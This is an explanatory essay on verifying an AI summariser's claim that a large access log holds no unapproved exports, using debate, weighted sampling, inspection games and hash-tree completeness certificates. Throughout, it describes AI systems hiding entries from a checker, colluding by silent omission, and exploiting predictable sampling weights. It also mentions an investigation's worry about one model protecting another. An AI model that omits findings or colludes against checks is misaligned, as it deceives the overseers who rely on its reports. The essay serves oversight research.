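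Reading the critical entries takes three minutes, but the rival AI may never find them. A log of 10 million entries contains about 50 trillion pairs, and testing them all at a million a second would take 19 months. Testing every group of three at that rate would take more than five million years. Sorting the exports by destination or customer makes the search far shorter, but only for schemes that the rival looks for.

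The rival may still have good evidence that something is wrong. For example, the company's outgoing traffic that month might be 40 gigabytes more than the approved exports can explain. The summariser divides the log by department and reports that each department's entries are in order. The rival can infer that at least one of these reports is false, or that the entries are acceptable separately but not together, but it can't tell the officer where to look. False summaries will pass if the officer sides with the summariser whenever the rival can't locate the flaw. But if the officer accepts the claim that there must be a flaw somewhere, a dishonest rival can defeat any true summary by making that claim.

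This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020) after running many debates with human participants. Its standard example is another "there are none" claim, about a number that is the product of two very large primes. Both AIs can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The liar claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. The honest AI knows that this is false but can't tell which range contains one.

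A log is easier to deal with than an obfuscated argument if one entry is enough to show the problem, because the rival AI can read all 10 million entries. Writing out every step of an argument would also avoid the difficulty, because the flaw would then be at a particular step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument written out in steps simple enough for a person to judge can be too long for an AI to produce. The AIs then have to break the claim into parts and explore only some of them, which lets the dishonest one obfuscate.

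### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the rival express doubt without having to locate the flaw. With the summariser as prover and the rival as estimator, the protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The summariser makes a claim, and the rival states how likely it is to be true.
2. The summariser breaks the claim into a few parts, and the rival gives a probability for each.
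3. The summariser picks a part whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. That part becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.
5. The summariser earns rewards for errors and inconsistencies in the rival's probabilities, in proportion to their size, but only if it named their direction correctly.

Suppose one of ten departments has leaked data and neither AI knows which. The rival gives each department a 90% chance of being clean. The summariser picks one and says that 90% is too low. The department probably is clean, but the rival's estimate was off by only ten percentage points, so the summariser gets little reward. If the summariser then divides that department into ten teams and disputes the rival's estimate for one of them, the error shrinks to about one point, so the summariser no longer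 benefits from hiding the flaw from both AIs.

An honest summariser also has to be able to win, and for this the argument must be *stable*. Let ε be the largest probability with which the answer to any single part is wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are distributed among the parts. The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them actually do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to turn out flawed, which gives ρ = 4 whether there are 30 studies or 30,000. (The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and a revision of July 2026 corrects the definition and the main theorem.)

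A claim that "there are none" is as unstable as an argument can be. If it requires all ten departments to be clean, and each is wrongly cleared 1% of the time, never two at once, then the conclusion is wrong 10% of the time, so ρ = 10. Splitting a log in half gives ρ = 2 at every level, and 10 million entries need 24 levels. The theorem then guarantees an honest summariser a reward of only 1/2²⁵, or about one 34-millionth. By the paper's estimate, training over d levels would need about ρ^d debates before it produced a useful signal. Here that is about 17 million debates, which is more than the number of entries.

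Without stability, the protocol is still sound because a rival with enough computing power can defeat false arguments, but honest summarisers may also lose. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which presents a newer protocol, also describes the prover-estimator method as a solution only for problems with sufficiently stable parts.

### False pointers

A rival that earns money for every correct pointer and loses nothing for a wrong one will point to anything remotely suspicious. If it names 100,000 entries, the officer needs 833 hours to read them. The correct pointer may be among them, but it's of little use if the officer stops after 3,000.

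The company can charge the rival for each false pointer. Let R be the reward for a true pointer, c the charge for a false one, and p the rival's own estimate of the probability that an entry is critical. The rival profits on average from reporting an entry when pR > (1 − p)c, or equivalently when p > c/(R + c). With a reward of $10,000 and a charge of $100, it will report entries it considers at least about 1% likely to be critical. If its estimates are accurate, the officer reads at most about 100 entries for each real find, which takes 50 minutes.

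A higher penalty saves reading time but also discourages the rival from pointing to entries that are probably harmless but might not be. A rival that wants to waste the officer's time may accept the penalties, so the company also needs to limit the number of pointers, and the rival should list its strongest ones first. False pointers can't make the officer reject a true summary as long as the officer reads each entry correctly. Debate has the harshest penalty, since an AI that bases its case on one wrong pointer loses the whole game.

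Most logs may contain nothing worth finding, so a rival paid only for hits could search honestly and earn nothing. If the company pays a flat fee instead, the rival can collect it without searching. The company could get around this by planting a few fake unapproved exports in the log and paying the fee only if the rival finds them. The fakes also give a rough measure of how often the rival misses things, as long as it can't tell them from real entries.

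### Models that miss the same things

A second reader adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the summariser and the rival each overlook 10% of critical entries, and their misses are independent, the probability that both overlook a given critical entry is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their misses have correlation r, the probability is 0.01 + 0.09r.

| Relation between the two AIs' misses | Chance that both miss a critical entry |
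|---|---|
| Independent | 1% |
| Correlation 0.2 | 2.8% |
| Correlation 0.77 | 7.9% |
| Identical | 10% |

The value 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, while the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting differs from reading logs, and some events surprise everyone, so the table only illustrates what a correlation of this size would do. At 0.77, the rival would reduce the share of missed entries from 10% to 7.9%, compared with 1% if its errors were independent of the summariser's.

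A rival AI from a different company can still miss the same entries as the summariser. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than by chance. The number of providers therefore overstates how varied a group of models is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers among models with the same developer or base architecture, and among more accurate models. Better models miss fewer entries, but they may share more of the misses that remain.

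Adding rival AIs doesn't help with a blind spot they all share. If every available model takes the same 7% of critical entries to be harmless, a hundred rivals will still miss them. A planted entry can reveal such a blind spot only if the person who planted it thought of the kind of entry the models miss.

If the rival is a copy of the summariser that receives the summary as somebody else's work, it may catch mistakes that the original let stand. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave an error uncorrected in their own text but correct the same kind of error when it comes from outside. The gap averaged 64.5% across the models tested. The copy won't help if, like the original, it reads the critical entry and classifies it as harmless.

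### Whether the officer can trust the rival

Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two AIs with the same abilities and the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. Guan and colleagues similarly object that debate gives the checker a powerful AI on its side, while oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any AI can be trusted. Both groups therefore propose protocols with a single untrusted AI. Most of these work only for claims that a small share of wrong answers can't overturn. The exception, from Chen, Kalai and Xi, requires the individual answers to come from a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic formula.

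Choosing a rival AI involves a trade-off between ability and independence. Irving and colleagues warn that if one AI is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other can't refute, and they suggest using two copies of the same model. But copies share blind spots and may find it easier to collude. A different model is less likely to share the summariser's mistakes or aims, though it may be worse at finding what the summariser has hidden.

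The two AIs can collude without any contact. A rival that finds the export can simply not report it, which looks the same as an honest search that found nothing. Debate discourages this by making one side's gain the other's loss. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both AIs for appearing honest, because they could then agree on a consistent set of lies. But an AI that cares about something other than its reward may still protect the other one. The METR investigators had this worry about GPT-5.6 Sol.

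Defenders of debate reply that the game is meant to produce honesty, so they are not simply assuming it. Telling the truth should be the best way to win, and neither AI has to argue for a falsehood. They also have a strong argument against relying on one AI. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that when a task needs human judgement that nobody can write down as a formula, the main theorems about single-prover proofs no longer hold, and competition between provers restores much of what those theorems provided. Chen, Kalai and Xi accept that no single-prover method can work for every task of this kind. The hard cases are those in which every individual answer has to be right, such as checking the claim "no unapproved exports". For this claim, when approval is a matter of human judgement, the critics have identified a real weakness in debate but have no replacement that takes fewer resources.

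The rival can help the officer even if the officer isn't sure it is honest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the log contains an unapproved export, and an honest rival would have a 90% chance of finding it. If the rival is certainly honest and reports nothing, the chance that the log contains an export falls to 1.1%. If there is a 50% chance that the rival is covering for the summariser, its silence lowers the figure only to 5.8%. Reading 3,000 random entries and finding nothing would lower the original 10% only to 9.997%.

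## Sampling some entries more heavily than others

The security officer can sample some of the 10 million entries more heavily than others. A salesperson's downloads in their last week at the company are more likely to include an unapproved export than an automated account's nightly backups. Reading more of the downloads and fewer of the backups can raise the chance of catching an export without taking more time. How much this helps depends on how well the officer guesses where to look, and on whether the person or AI hiding the export can predict where that will be.

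### Dividing the log into strata

In *stratified sampling*, the checker sorts the entries into groups, called strata, and decides separately how many to read from each. If stratum h has N_h entries, one of them critical, and the checker reads n_h of them at random, it finds the critical entry with probability n_h/N_h. If the checker believes the critical entry is in stratum h with probability π_h, its overall chance of finding it is the sum of π_h × n_h/N_h over all strata.

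Suppose departing staff made 50,000 of the entries, and the officer thinks there is a 70% chance that the hidden export is among them. The officer reads 2,000 of these entries and 1,000 of the other 9.95 million. The chance of catching the export is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 0.01%, or 2.8%, compared with 0.03% for a uniform sample. If the export is among the other entries, the chance is only 0.01%, a third of the chance with a uniform sample.

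Sorting the entries into strata doesn't help if the officer reads the same share of each stratum, because every entry still has a 0.03% chance of being opened.

An officer who fully trusted the 70% estimate would use all 3,000 reads on departing staff, which would give a 4.2% chance of success. Anyone with trustworthy estimates should read the most suspicious entries first. Random selection protects against wrong estimates and against liars who know the estimates.

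### Weighting by value

Financial auditors often give larger amounts a greater chance of being sampled. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) recommends *monetary-unit sampling* for finding overstated amounts when the auditor expects little error in total. Every dollar has an equal chance of selection, and the auditor examines the payment that contains the selected dollar. If the auditor makes k selections, a payment of x dollars out of a total of X has about a kx/X chance of being examined, as long as that figure is small.

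Suppose an agency has spent $100 million in 50,000 payments, and an auditor selects 100 of those dollars at random. If $3 million went to fraudsters, each selected dollar has a 3% chance of being part of it, and the chance of selecting at least one fraudulent dollar is 1 − 0.97^100, or 95%. That chance is the same whether the $3 million went out in one payment or a thousand. If it went out in one payment, a uniform sample of 100 payments would have a 0.2% chance of including it.

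The officer can weight exports by their number of rows in the same way. Splitting the customer list into six exports kept the salesperson below the security team's threshold, but it doesn't help against this method, because the six exports together contain as many rows as a single export would. The officer still has to recognise a harmless-looking export as part of a theft.

Weighting by value works badly if the recorded value understates the harm. GAO restricts monetary-unit sampling to cases where an item can't be wrong by more than its recorded amount. An invoice recorded at $1,000 can be overstated by at most $1,000, but it could be understated by $1 million and would still be as unlikely to be selected as any other $1,000 item. In the access log, an export of ten rows would almost never be selected, even if those rows held the administrators' passwords.

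An auditor may also examine every large item and sample the rest. In GAO's example, the auditor checks all inventory items above $10 million. The auditor can't use clean results from the large items as evidence about the small ones. When GAO's auditors add up how much could still be wrong in the accounts, they treat amounts too small to test as entirely overstated. An officer who never opens low-value entries should make an equally pessimistic assumption about them.

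### Weighting by suspicion

Most log entries have no price, but a program can give each one a suspicion score. In *importance sampling*, the checker picks entries with probabilities based on such a score. If entry i has score s_i and the scores add up to S, the checker reads it with probability k × s_i/S, up to a maximum of 1. Under uniform sampling the probability is k/n, so weighting multiplies an entry's chance by the ratio of its score to the average score.

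Suppose a program flags 10,000 of the 10 million entries, and the officer has 3,000 reads. The outcome depends on how heavily the officer weights the flagged entries:

| Weight of a flagged entry (others have 1) | Chance of a catch if the program flagged the critical entry | Chance if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 0.0027% |
| Read flagged entries only | 30% | 0% |

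A weight of 100 makes a catch 91 times as likely if the critical entry has a high score, and only 9% less likely if it has a low one. Raising the weight to 10,000 increases the chance another tenfold if the score is high, but cuts it tenfold if the score is low.

Even a weak score can be worth using. The flagged entries make up 0.1% of the log, so reading only these beats uniform sampling whenever they have more than a 0.1% chance of including the critical entry. Any score that does better than chance meets this condition, provided nobody is exploiting it.

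Weighted samples can also measure how well a program finds rare things. The checker has to correct for the weighting, so an entry that was 100 times as likely to be selected as in a uniform sample counts for a hundredth as much in the total. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that if a share ε of the items are positive, the number of labels a uniform sample needs to estimate a program's recall, the share of positive items it finds, grows in proportion to 1/ε. For a program with a recall of 90%, a standard error of five percentage points takes about 36,000 labels if one item in 1,000 is positive, and 36 million if one in a million is.

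Marchant and Rubinstein's method, *adaptive importance sampling*, starts from the program's own scores. A person labels a small batch of items, and the method updates its estimate of where the positives are and uses it to choose the next batch. They tested it on seven datasets with known labels, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. In one dataset, only about 50 of the 53,753 pairs of records referred to the same thing. Uniform sampling and proportional stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the weighted methods on that dataset. After 2,000 labels, the adaptive method was the best or level with the best on six of the seven datasets. It had little advantage over fixed weights where the program's scores were already accurate.

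These experiments measured the accuracy of an overall performance score. That estimate can be excellent even if the checker never opens a particular positive item. Also, nobody had arranged the data to defeat the scores.

### A liar who knows the weights

If the liar knows that the officer reads only flagged entries, it can safely hide anything the program didn't flag. Game theorists study such problems as *inspection games*. Von Stengel (2014) defines these as games in which an inspector with limited resources verifies that another party is meeting legal obligations it has an incentive to violate. Tax audits, arms control and fare evasion are standard applications. In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) trace the field to disarmament problems of the 1960s and include checking reported data among its main models.

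Let v_i be the harm to the company if entry i of the log is critical and stays hidden. The officer chooses the probability p_i of reading each entry, and with k reads these probabilities add up to k. If reading an entry prevents the harm, the expected loss from hiding entry i is v_i(1 − p_i). The liar knows the probabilities but not which entries the officer will draw, and hides the entry with the largest expected loss. The officer wants to make that largest loss as small as possible.

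1. Pick a target λ for the worst expected loss. The officer needs v_i(1 − p_i) ≤ λ for every entry.
2. Rearranging gives p_i ≥ 1 − λ/v_i. If v_i is below λ, the right-hand side is negative and the officer can leave the entry unread.
3. The cheapest way to meet the target is therefore p_i = max(0, 1 − λ/v_i).
4. A lower λ requires more reads. The officer lowers it until the probabilities add up to k, and no smaller worst-case loss is possible with that budget.

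Suppose a log has 1,000 entries of harm 100 and 999,000 entries of harm 1, and the officer has 500 reads. If λ is at least 1, the officer can skip all the low-harm entries. The other 1,000 need 1,000 × (1 − λ/100) reads. Setting this equal to 500 gives λ = 50, so the officer reads each high-harm entry with probability one half.

| Method, with 500 reads | Chance of reading a high-harm entry | Chance of reading a low-harm entry | Worst expected loss |
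|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.05% | 0.05% | 99.95 |
| In proportion to harm | 4.5% | 0.045% | 95.5 |
| Best defence | 50% | 0% | 50 |

Weighting entries in proportion to harm, as in monetary-unit sampling, barely helps here because low-harm entries together account for 91% of the total harm and so take up most of the reads. Auditors use that method because they care about the total error in the accounts, whereas the officer is guarding against one hidden entry.

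The officer also has to pick a new random half of the high-harm entries each time. If the liar knows which 500 the officer will read, it hides one of the other 500 and the expected loss is back to 100. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) makes the same point about police patrols and checkpoints, where attackers can exploit predictable routines. According to *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025), randomised plans of this type have guided patrols across the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport and the screening of more than 800 million US air passengers a year. These deployments show that the method is practical, but not how many attacks it has prevented.

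An expected loss of 50 means that the company suffers a harm of 100 half the time. To have a 95% chance of catching any hidden high-harm entry, the officer needs to read 950 entries. This would be a sound check of the claim "no critical entries among these 1,000", but it would provide no evidence about the remaining 999,000.

Extra reads reduce the worst expected loss quickly until it reaches 1. This happens at 990 reads, when every high-harm entry has a 99% chance of being opened. Lowering the loss to 0.9 takes another 99,900 reads, because the officer has to start reading the low-harm entries.

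If every entry has the same harm v, the formula gives each one the same probability, k/n, and the worst expected loss is v(1 − k/n). Uniform sampling is the best defence in this case because the probabilities must add up to k. Raising one entry above k/n pushes another below it, and the liar hides that one. The officer's chance of catching an omission in the access log therefore remains 0.03%.

Sampling the dangerous entries more heavily helps only if there are few enough of them for reviewers to read a good share. If 100,000 entries, rather than 1,000, had a harm of 100, then 500 reads would lower the worst expected loss only from 99.95 to 99.5.

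The formula assumes the worst case, in which the liar can choose where the critical entry goes. In practice, the salesperson controls where the unapproved export appears in the log, and the summariser only decides whether to report it. If the salesperson doesn't know how the officer weights the entries, a good suspicion score still helps, even against a summariser that does know. But a summariser that handles a new log every day can report honestly until a critical entry has a low weight, then omit it.

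A liar might also hide several entries at once. *Additive Security Games* (2022) analyses attacks on several targets whose harms add up, where the expected outcome depends only on each target's probabilities of attack and defence. Under that model, hiding two high-harm entries would double the expected loss to 100. In a log, however, catching one omission discredits the whole summary. If the officer then rereads all the high-harm entries in time, the liar succeeds only when both hidden entries stay unread, which has a probability of about one quarter. The expected loss is 200 × 1/4, or 50, the same as for one hidden entry. With three, it drops to about 37.

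### Keeping the weights reliable

All of this relies on the officer knowing the harms. Krever and colleagues note that researchers can reconstruct patrol routes from maps but haven't had access to data on what each target is worth. The officer has a similar difficulty, because log entries don't come with harm figures. If the officer values an entry at 1 when it could do harm of 100, an officer following the "best defence" never reads it, and the liar can cause the full 100 without being caught.

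One safeguard is to reserve part of the budget for uniform sampling. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing a share δ of the ordinary distribution into the weighted one so that people can reuse the labels to measure other things. This also guarantees every entry a chance of at least about δk/n of being read. If the officer reserves 300 of the 3,000 reads, the chance of finding any other entry through weighted sampling falls by a tenth.

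The 300 uniform reads have only a 0.003% chance of including a particular misjudged entry. They are much better at revealing widespread errors in the scores. If 1% of all entries are dangerous ones that the program rated as harmless, the uniform reads have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the officer then knows to revise the scores.

Keeping the weights secret helps less than it might seem, because the best defence above already assumes that the liar knows them. Krever and colleagues point out that in a game where one side's loss is the other's gain, the defender's best strategy is the same whether or not the attacker sees it first. Avenhaus and colleagues treat announcing the inspection plan and committing to it as a natural part of these games. Until the summary is final, though, the officer has to keep secret which entries were drawn.

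If the harms are equal, the officer gains nothing by choosing secret weights at random. To a lying summariser, each entry's chance of being opened is the average over all the weights the officer might have chosen, which is again k/n. Secrecy helps when the weights reflect real information that the summariser lacks, such as a tip from the personnel department that someone is about to leave. This advantage fades if the summariser can see which entries the officer opened in earlier logs and work out the pattern.

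The officer should also build the strata from fields that the summariser can't influence. The database records the user, the time and the number of rows before the summariser sees the log, and a digest protects them from later changes. The summariser does control any score it produces, and a dishonest one will rate the entry it is hiding as harmless. The officer can still use that score safely by letting it raise an entry's weight but never lower it.

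*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), which divides an audit budget among types of alert, explicitly makes similar assumptions. It assumes that fixed rules assign events to types (for example, a doctor opening the record of a patient who isn't theirs), that the alert history is tamper-proof, and that adversaries have almost no chance of distorting how often each type occurs. People whose actions appear in the log may have more influence than the paper assumes. For example, the salesperson who used three colleagues' accounts changed what the user field recorded without altering the log itself.

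Fixed rules can narrow a search of hospital records to a small fraction of the log. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan (2019) studied 10 million real access events from a large academic medical centre, of which over 26,000 were alerts. An officer with 3,000 reads could examine more than a tenth of those alerts. However, Yan says that most alerts are false positives, that budgets are too small to make a catch likely, and that attackers can adapt. Yan proposes warning some users, when they make a suspicious request, that the hospital may audit it. In experiments on these events with a model of the attacker's behaviour, the auditor did significantly better with warnings than without. A warning might make the salesperson reconsider, but it comes too early to affect a summariser that reads the log afterwards.

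### Testing what the search left out

Weighted sampling leaves most of the log almost unread, and auditors and lawyers have standard tests for such a remainder. Auditors use *discovery sampling* to look for something that should hardly ever occur, such as fraud. According to GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, an older guide, the auditor chooses a rate of fraud that would be intolerable and the desired probability of finding at least one case if the true rate is that high, then looks up the sample size in a table. For 500 items, an intolerable rate of 1% and a probability of 95%, the auditor has to examine 225 items. If only one of the 500 is fraudulent, a sample of that size has a 45% chance of finding it.

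GAO's current manual uses similar reasoning to test whether an agency follows its own rules. If 45 randomly selected items show no violations, the auditor can be 90% confident that the true violation rate is below 5%. The manual's examples of violations include an invoice that no authorised person has approved and initialled, which closely resembles an unapproved export. At a rate just under 5%, a file of 10 million invoices would contain almost 500,000 without approval.

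That tolerance makes sense for an auditor checking whether the approval process generally works, but not for testing a claim that a single case can disprove. GAO does tell auditors not to assume that a case of fraud is isolated, so finding even one case should prompt a wider search.

In a large lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. A program ranks the documents, people review those with high scores, and the rest go unread into a discard pile. In an *elusion test*, lawyers then read a random sample of that pile. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a help page for widely used review software, defines the elusion rate as the fraction of documents in the pile that are relevant.

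A review can have a low elusion rate and still miss a large share of the relevant documents. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation (Part I)*, from the e-discovery association ACEDS, criticises the habit of choosing a 95% confidence level and an interval of 2% to 5% regardless of the case. A 5% interval requires a sample of about 385 documents. Suppose the review found 10,000 relevant documents, the discard pile holds 900,000, and all 385 sampled documents are irrelevant. By the rule of three, up to 0.78% of the pile could still be relevant, which is about 7,000 documents. The review may therefore have found only 59% of the relevant documents.

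ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation (Part II)* instead derives the sample size from the number of relevant documents found, the size of the discard pile, the expected elusion rate and the lowest acceptable recall. In its example, a recall of at least 80% allows at most 2,500 missed documents, or 0.28% of the discard pile. To show that recall is that high, the lawyers would have to read about 1,080 discarded documents and find none relevant.

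The test also assumes that the reviewers' decisions were correct. If they marked irrelevant documents as relevant, or rejected relevant ones, the calculated recall is too high. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected, as well as the discard pile. Lawyers had no official standard for any of this when Grossman surveyed the field in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* in January 2021. In September 2023, The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* gave practitioners guidance on validation measures and sample sizes.

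The officer can run an elusion test on the summariser's list of 212 exports by treating the other 9,999,788 entries as the discard pile. As before, if a random sample of 3,000 of those entries contained no exports, about 10,000 exports could be missing from the list, which would then contain only 2% of the total.

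## Certificates that nothing matching a rule was left out

A *completeness certificate* is a short proof that a list contains every entry in a fixed log that matches a stated rule, such as "the entry records an export". It can show that the summariser's list of 212 exports omits none, whereas sampling the entries outside the list can't rule out thousands of omissions. The rule has to be mechanical, and the officer needs to get a digest of the log from a source other than the summariser.

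### Hash trees

To check one entry against an ordinary digest, the officer would have to hash the entire log again. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, avoids this. Take a log of eight entries and a hash function H that turns any input into 32 bytes:

1. Hash each entry, which gives h1 to h8.
2. Hash the results in pairs: h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78.
3. Do the same again: h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78).
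4. Hash the last two together. The result, called the root, is the log's digest.

Suppose the officer has kept only the root and asks for entry 6. The summariser sends the entry together with h5, h78 and h1234. The officer hashes entry 6, combines the result with h5 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234 to get the root. If this matches the stored root, the entry is genuine, because nobody can feasibly find a different entry that leads to the same root. The three extra hashes are called a *membership proof*.

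Doubling the log adds only one hash to a membership proof. A log of 10 million entries needs a tree with 24 levels, so a proof takes 24 hashes of 32 bytes, or 768 bytes. Older logging systems used a chain in which each hash covers the entry and the previous hash, so a proof had to include everything between the entry and the hash it was checked against. Crosby and Wallach compare the two in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. For a log of 80 million events, a membership proof might need 800 megabytes with the chain, but needs about 3 kilobytes with their tree.

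Membership proofs don't expose omissions, because the summariser can supply valid ones for 211 exports and never mention the 212th. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes the same limit in Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. Chrome can use a short proof to confirm that the log includes a given certificate, but an auditor still has to scan the whole log to find fraudulently obtained certificates.

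### Neighbours in a sorted list

A reader can tell that a word isn't in a dictionary by looking at the words just before and after where it would be. The same check works for a log if a trusted program sorts the entries and builds the hash tree over the sorted list.

Suppose the program sorts the access log by the number of rows exported. To show that no export had between 150,000 and 200,000 rows, the summariser gives the officer two entries, one with 149,200 rows and one with 203,000, and a membership proof for each. The proofs also reveal the entries' positions, because each step up the tree joins a hash on the left to one on the right. If the positions are consecutive, no entry lies between them. The two proofs take 1,536 bytes together. If some exports fall in the range, the summariser lists them with the entry just outside it at each end, and the officer checks that the positions have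 no gaps.

Database researchers developed this idea for companies that let outside servers answer questions about their data. Pang, Jain and colleagues (2005), in *Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Results in Data Publishing*, call an answer complete if it includes every record that satisfies the query. In their example, a manager asks for everyone earning less than $10,000 from a table with salaries of $2,000, $3,500, $8,010, $12,100 and $25,000. In an earlier scheme by Devanbu and co-authors, the server returns the first four records and proves that they are consecutive. The fourth is above the limit, so no later record can qualify. This discloses a salary that some users may not be allowed to see, so Pang and colleagues devised a way to prove that the next salary exceeds the limit without revealing it. In both schemes the company signs the data, so users don't have to trust the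 server.

The internet's domain name system (DNS) proves that a name doesn't exist by identifying the existing names on either side of it. *Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS* (Gieben and Mekking, 2014) explains why simpler methods fail. Nobody can sign a denial in advance for every name that doesn't exist, and an attacker could reuse a generic signed denial to deny names that do. The owner of example.org instead signs an *NSEC record*, which gives d.example.org as the next name after a.example.org. This proves that b.example.org doesn't exist. An attacker could reuse the record to deny c.example.org, but that name doesn't exist either. However, anyone can list all the names by following the records from one to the next. A company that proves absences from its log this way would likewise disclose neighbouring entries.

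Google's verifiable map gives every possible key a fixed place in an enormous, almost entirely empty tree. A proof that a key's place is empty shows that the key is absent. This would suit checking, for example, whether a particular approval number is in the company's register.

Ethereum, a public ledger run by many computers, still lacks such a check for its own logs. Most users ask a remote provider for the log entries that concern them. According to a proposal on Ethereum's site, they can verify each entry they receive but can't practically verify that the provider withheld none. In *EIP-8304*, Felföldi (2026) proposes that the network itself maintain sorted index tables and record their roots. In the draft's worked example, Alice's two outgoing transfers are directly between entries of another type and Bob's entries, so anyone can see that she made no third transfer in that period.

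### Subtrees marked "no match"

Each tree can sort the log in only one order, so sorting by user as well as by row count requires a second tree. Crosby and Wallach instead keep the log in its original order and attach a summary to every node, a method they call *Merkle aggregation*.

In the earlier log of eight entries, the exports are at positions 2, 5 and 6. A trusted program flags these three entries, then flags every node above them. The nodes above entries 3–4 and 7–8 have no exports below them, so they stay unflagged. Each hash covers the flags beneath it, and the root hash also covers the root's own flag, so changing any flag changes the root hash.

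To prove that the three exports are the only ones, the summariser sends those entries along with the hashes and flags for entry 1, entries 3–4 and entries 7–8. The officer recomputes the root and checks that every part the summariser left unopened is unflagged. To hide entry 6, the summariser would have to leave it unopened and send only its hash and a flag. If the flag is true, the officer sees that an export is missing, and if it is false, the root comes out wrong.

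For 212 exports among 10 million entries, the certificate needs at most 212 × 768 bytes of hashes, or about 163 kilobytes, plus the flags and the exports themselves. If the log has no exports, the root is unflagged, and in a full tree one hash and one flag are enough to prove that there are none.

The summaries can hold more than a yes or no. If each node stores the largest row count beneath it, the officer can ask for all exports above any threshold and choose the threshold later. A node can also store the earliest and latest times, or a *Bloom filter*, a string of bits in which each keyword switches on a few. If any of a keyword's bits is off, nothing below that node contains the keyword. If all of them are on, the keyword may be there, or other keywords may have switched on the same bits. Crosby and Wallach allow only false matches, which add some reading, because a false "no match" could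 hide an entry.

Bloom filters become less useful as they fill up. In the developers' discussion of *EIP-8304* (2026), one team measured Ethereum's filters over 2,048 blocks, the batches in which the ledger stores its data. The median filter had 1,473 of its 2,048 bits switched on, so even a search with no results could require opening more than a third of the blocks.

### What the certificate guarantees

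If the certificate passes, the list contains every entry that matches this mechanical rule in the log with this digest. Hiding one entry is as detectable as hiding a million, because the summariser can't produce a valid certificate in either case. The swap proof doesn't apply, because the answers for a clean log don't fit the root the officer already holds.

The guarantee depends on the summariser having limited computing power. Someone who could find two inputs with the same hash could replace an export with a harmless entry and leave the root unchanged. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* notes that SHA-1 was a reasonable hash function in 1995 and that researchers broke it in 2017. A company that keeps logs for decades may need to hash them again with a newer function while it can still trust the old digest.

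### Proofs for queries nobody planned

Crosby and Wallach point out that whoever creates a log has to choose its summaries at the start, which restricts later queries. If nobody stored the destination of each export, the tree can't show that a list of exports to a particular address is complete. Storing more summaries also takes more space. In their prototype, 14 gigabytes of log data needed a 13.6-gigabyte tree, and summaries made up half of the tree's hash-and-summary data.

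A *succinct proof* can show that a computer ran a given query correctly over the whole log, even if nobody had the query in mind when they took the digest. It works roughly as follows:

1. A trusted party takes a digest of the log in a form that suits the proof system.
2. The checker chooses a query, and software translates it into equations. For the rule "more than 150,000 rows", the equations force a mark of 1 on each entry above the threshold and 0 on every other entry.
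3. The prover runs the query and fills in the marks and all the intermediate values.
4. The prover produces a short proof that every equation holds and that the entries fit the digest.
5. The checker verifies the proof without reading the log.

Hiding one export means giving it a false mark, which breaks an equation. The proof system encodes the equations as polynomials, so even one broken equation is easy to detect.

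With such a proof, the summariser can compare the log with other records. Suppose an export counts as approved if its approval number is in the company's register. *PoneglyphDB* (Gu, Fang and Nawab, 2024) describes a proof for matching two tables. The prover separates the records that have a match in the other table from those that don't, then proves that the second group has no matches. Applied to the exports and the register, this would give a certified list of exports without a valid number. The officer would also need a digest of the register, because otherwise somebody could add a number to it afterwards.

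Gu and colleagues' proofs also keep the data secret, so an outside auditor learns the answer to the query and little else. A proof is worth producing when the person who needs the answer can't access the log, or when many people need the same assurance.

Proving a query takes much more work than running it. The systems in this table ran different queries from the same standard business benchmark, on different computers, so the comparison is rough. The last column assumes that proving time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

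| Source | Rows | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size | Estimated time to prove for 10 million rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IntegriDB* | 6 million | 107 minutes | 0.23 seconds | 184 KB | 3 hours |
| Gu and colleagues | 60,000 | 3–5 minutes | 0.6–0.7 seconds | 9–30 KB | 7–15 hours |
| Namboothiry and colleagues | 1 million | 55 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 24 KB | 9 minutes |

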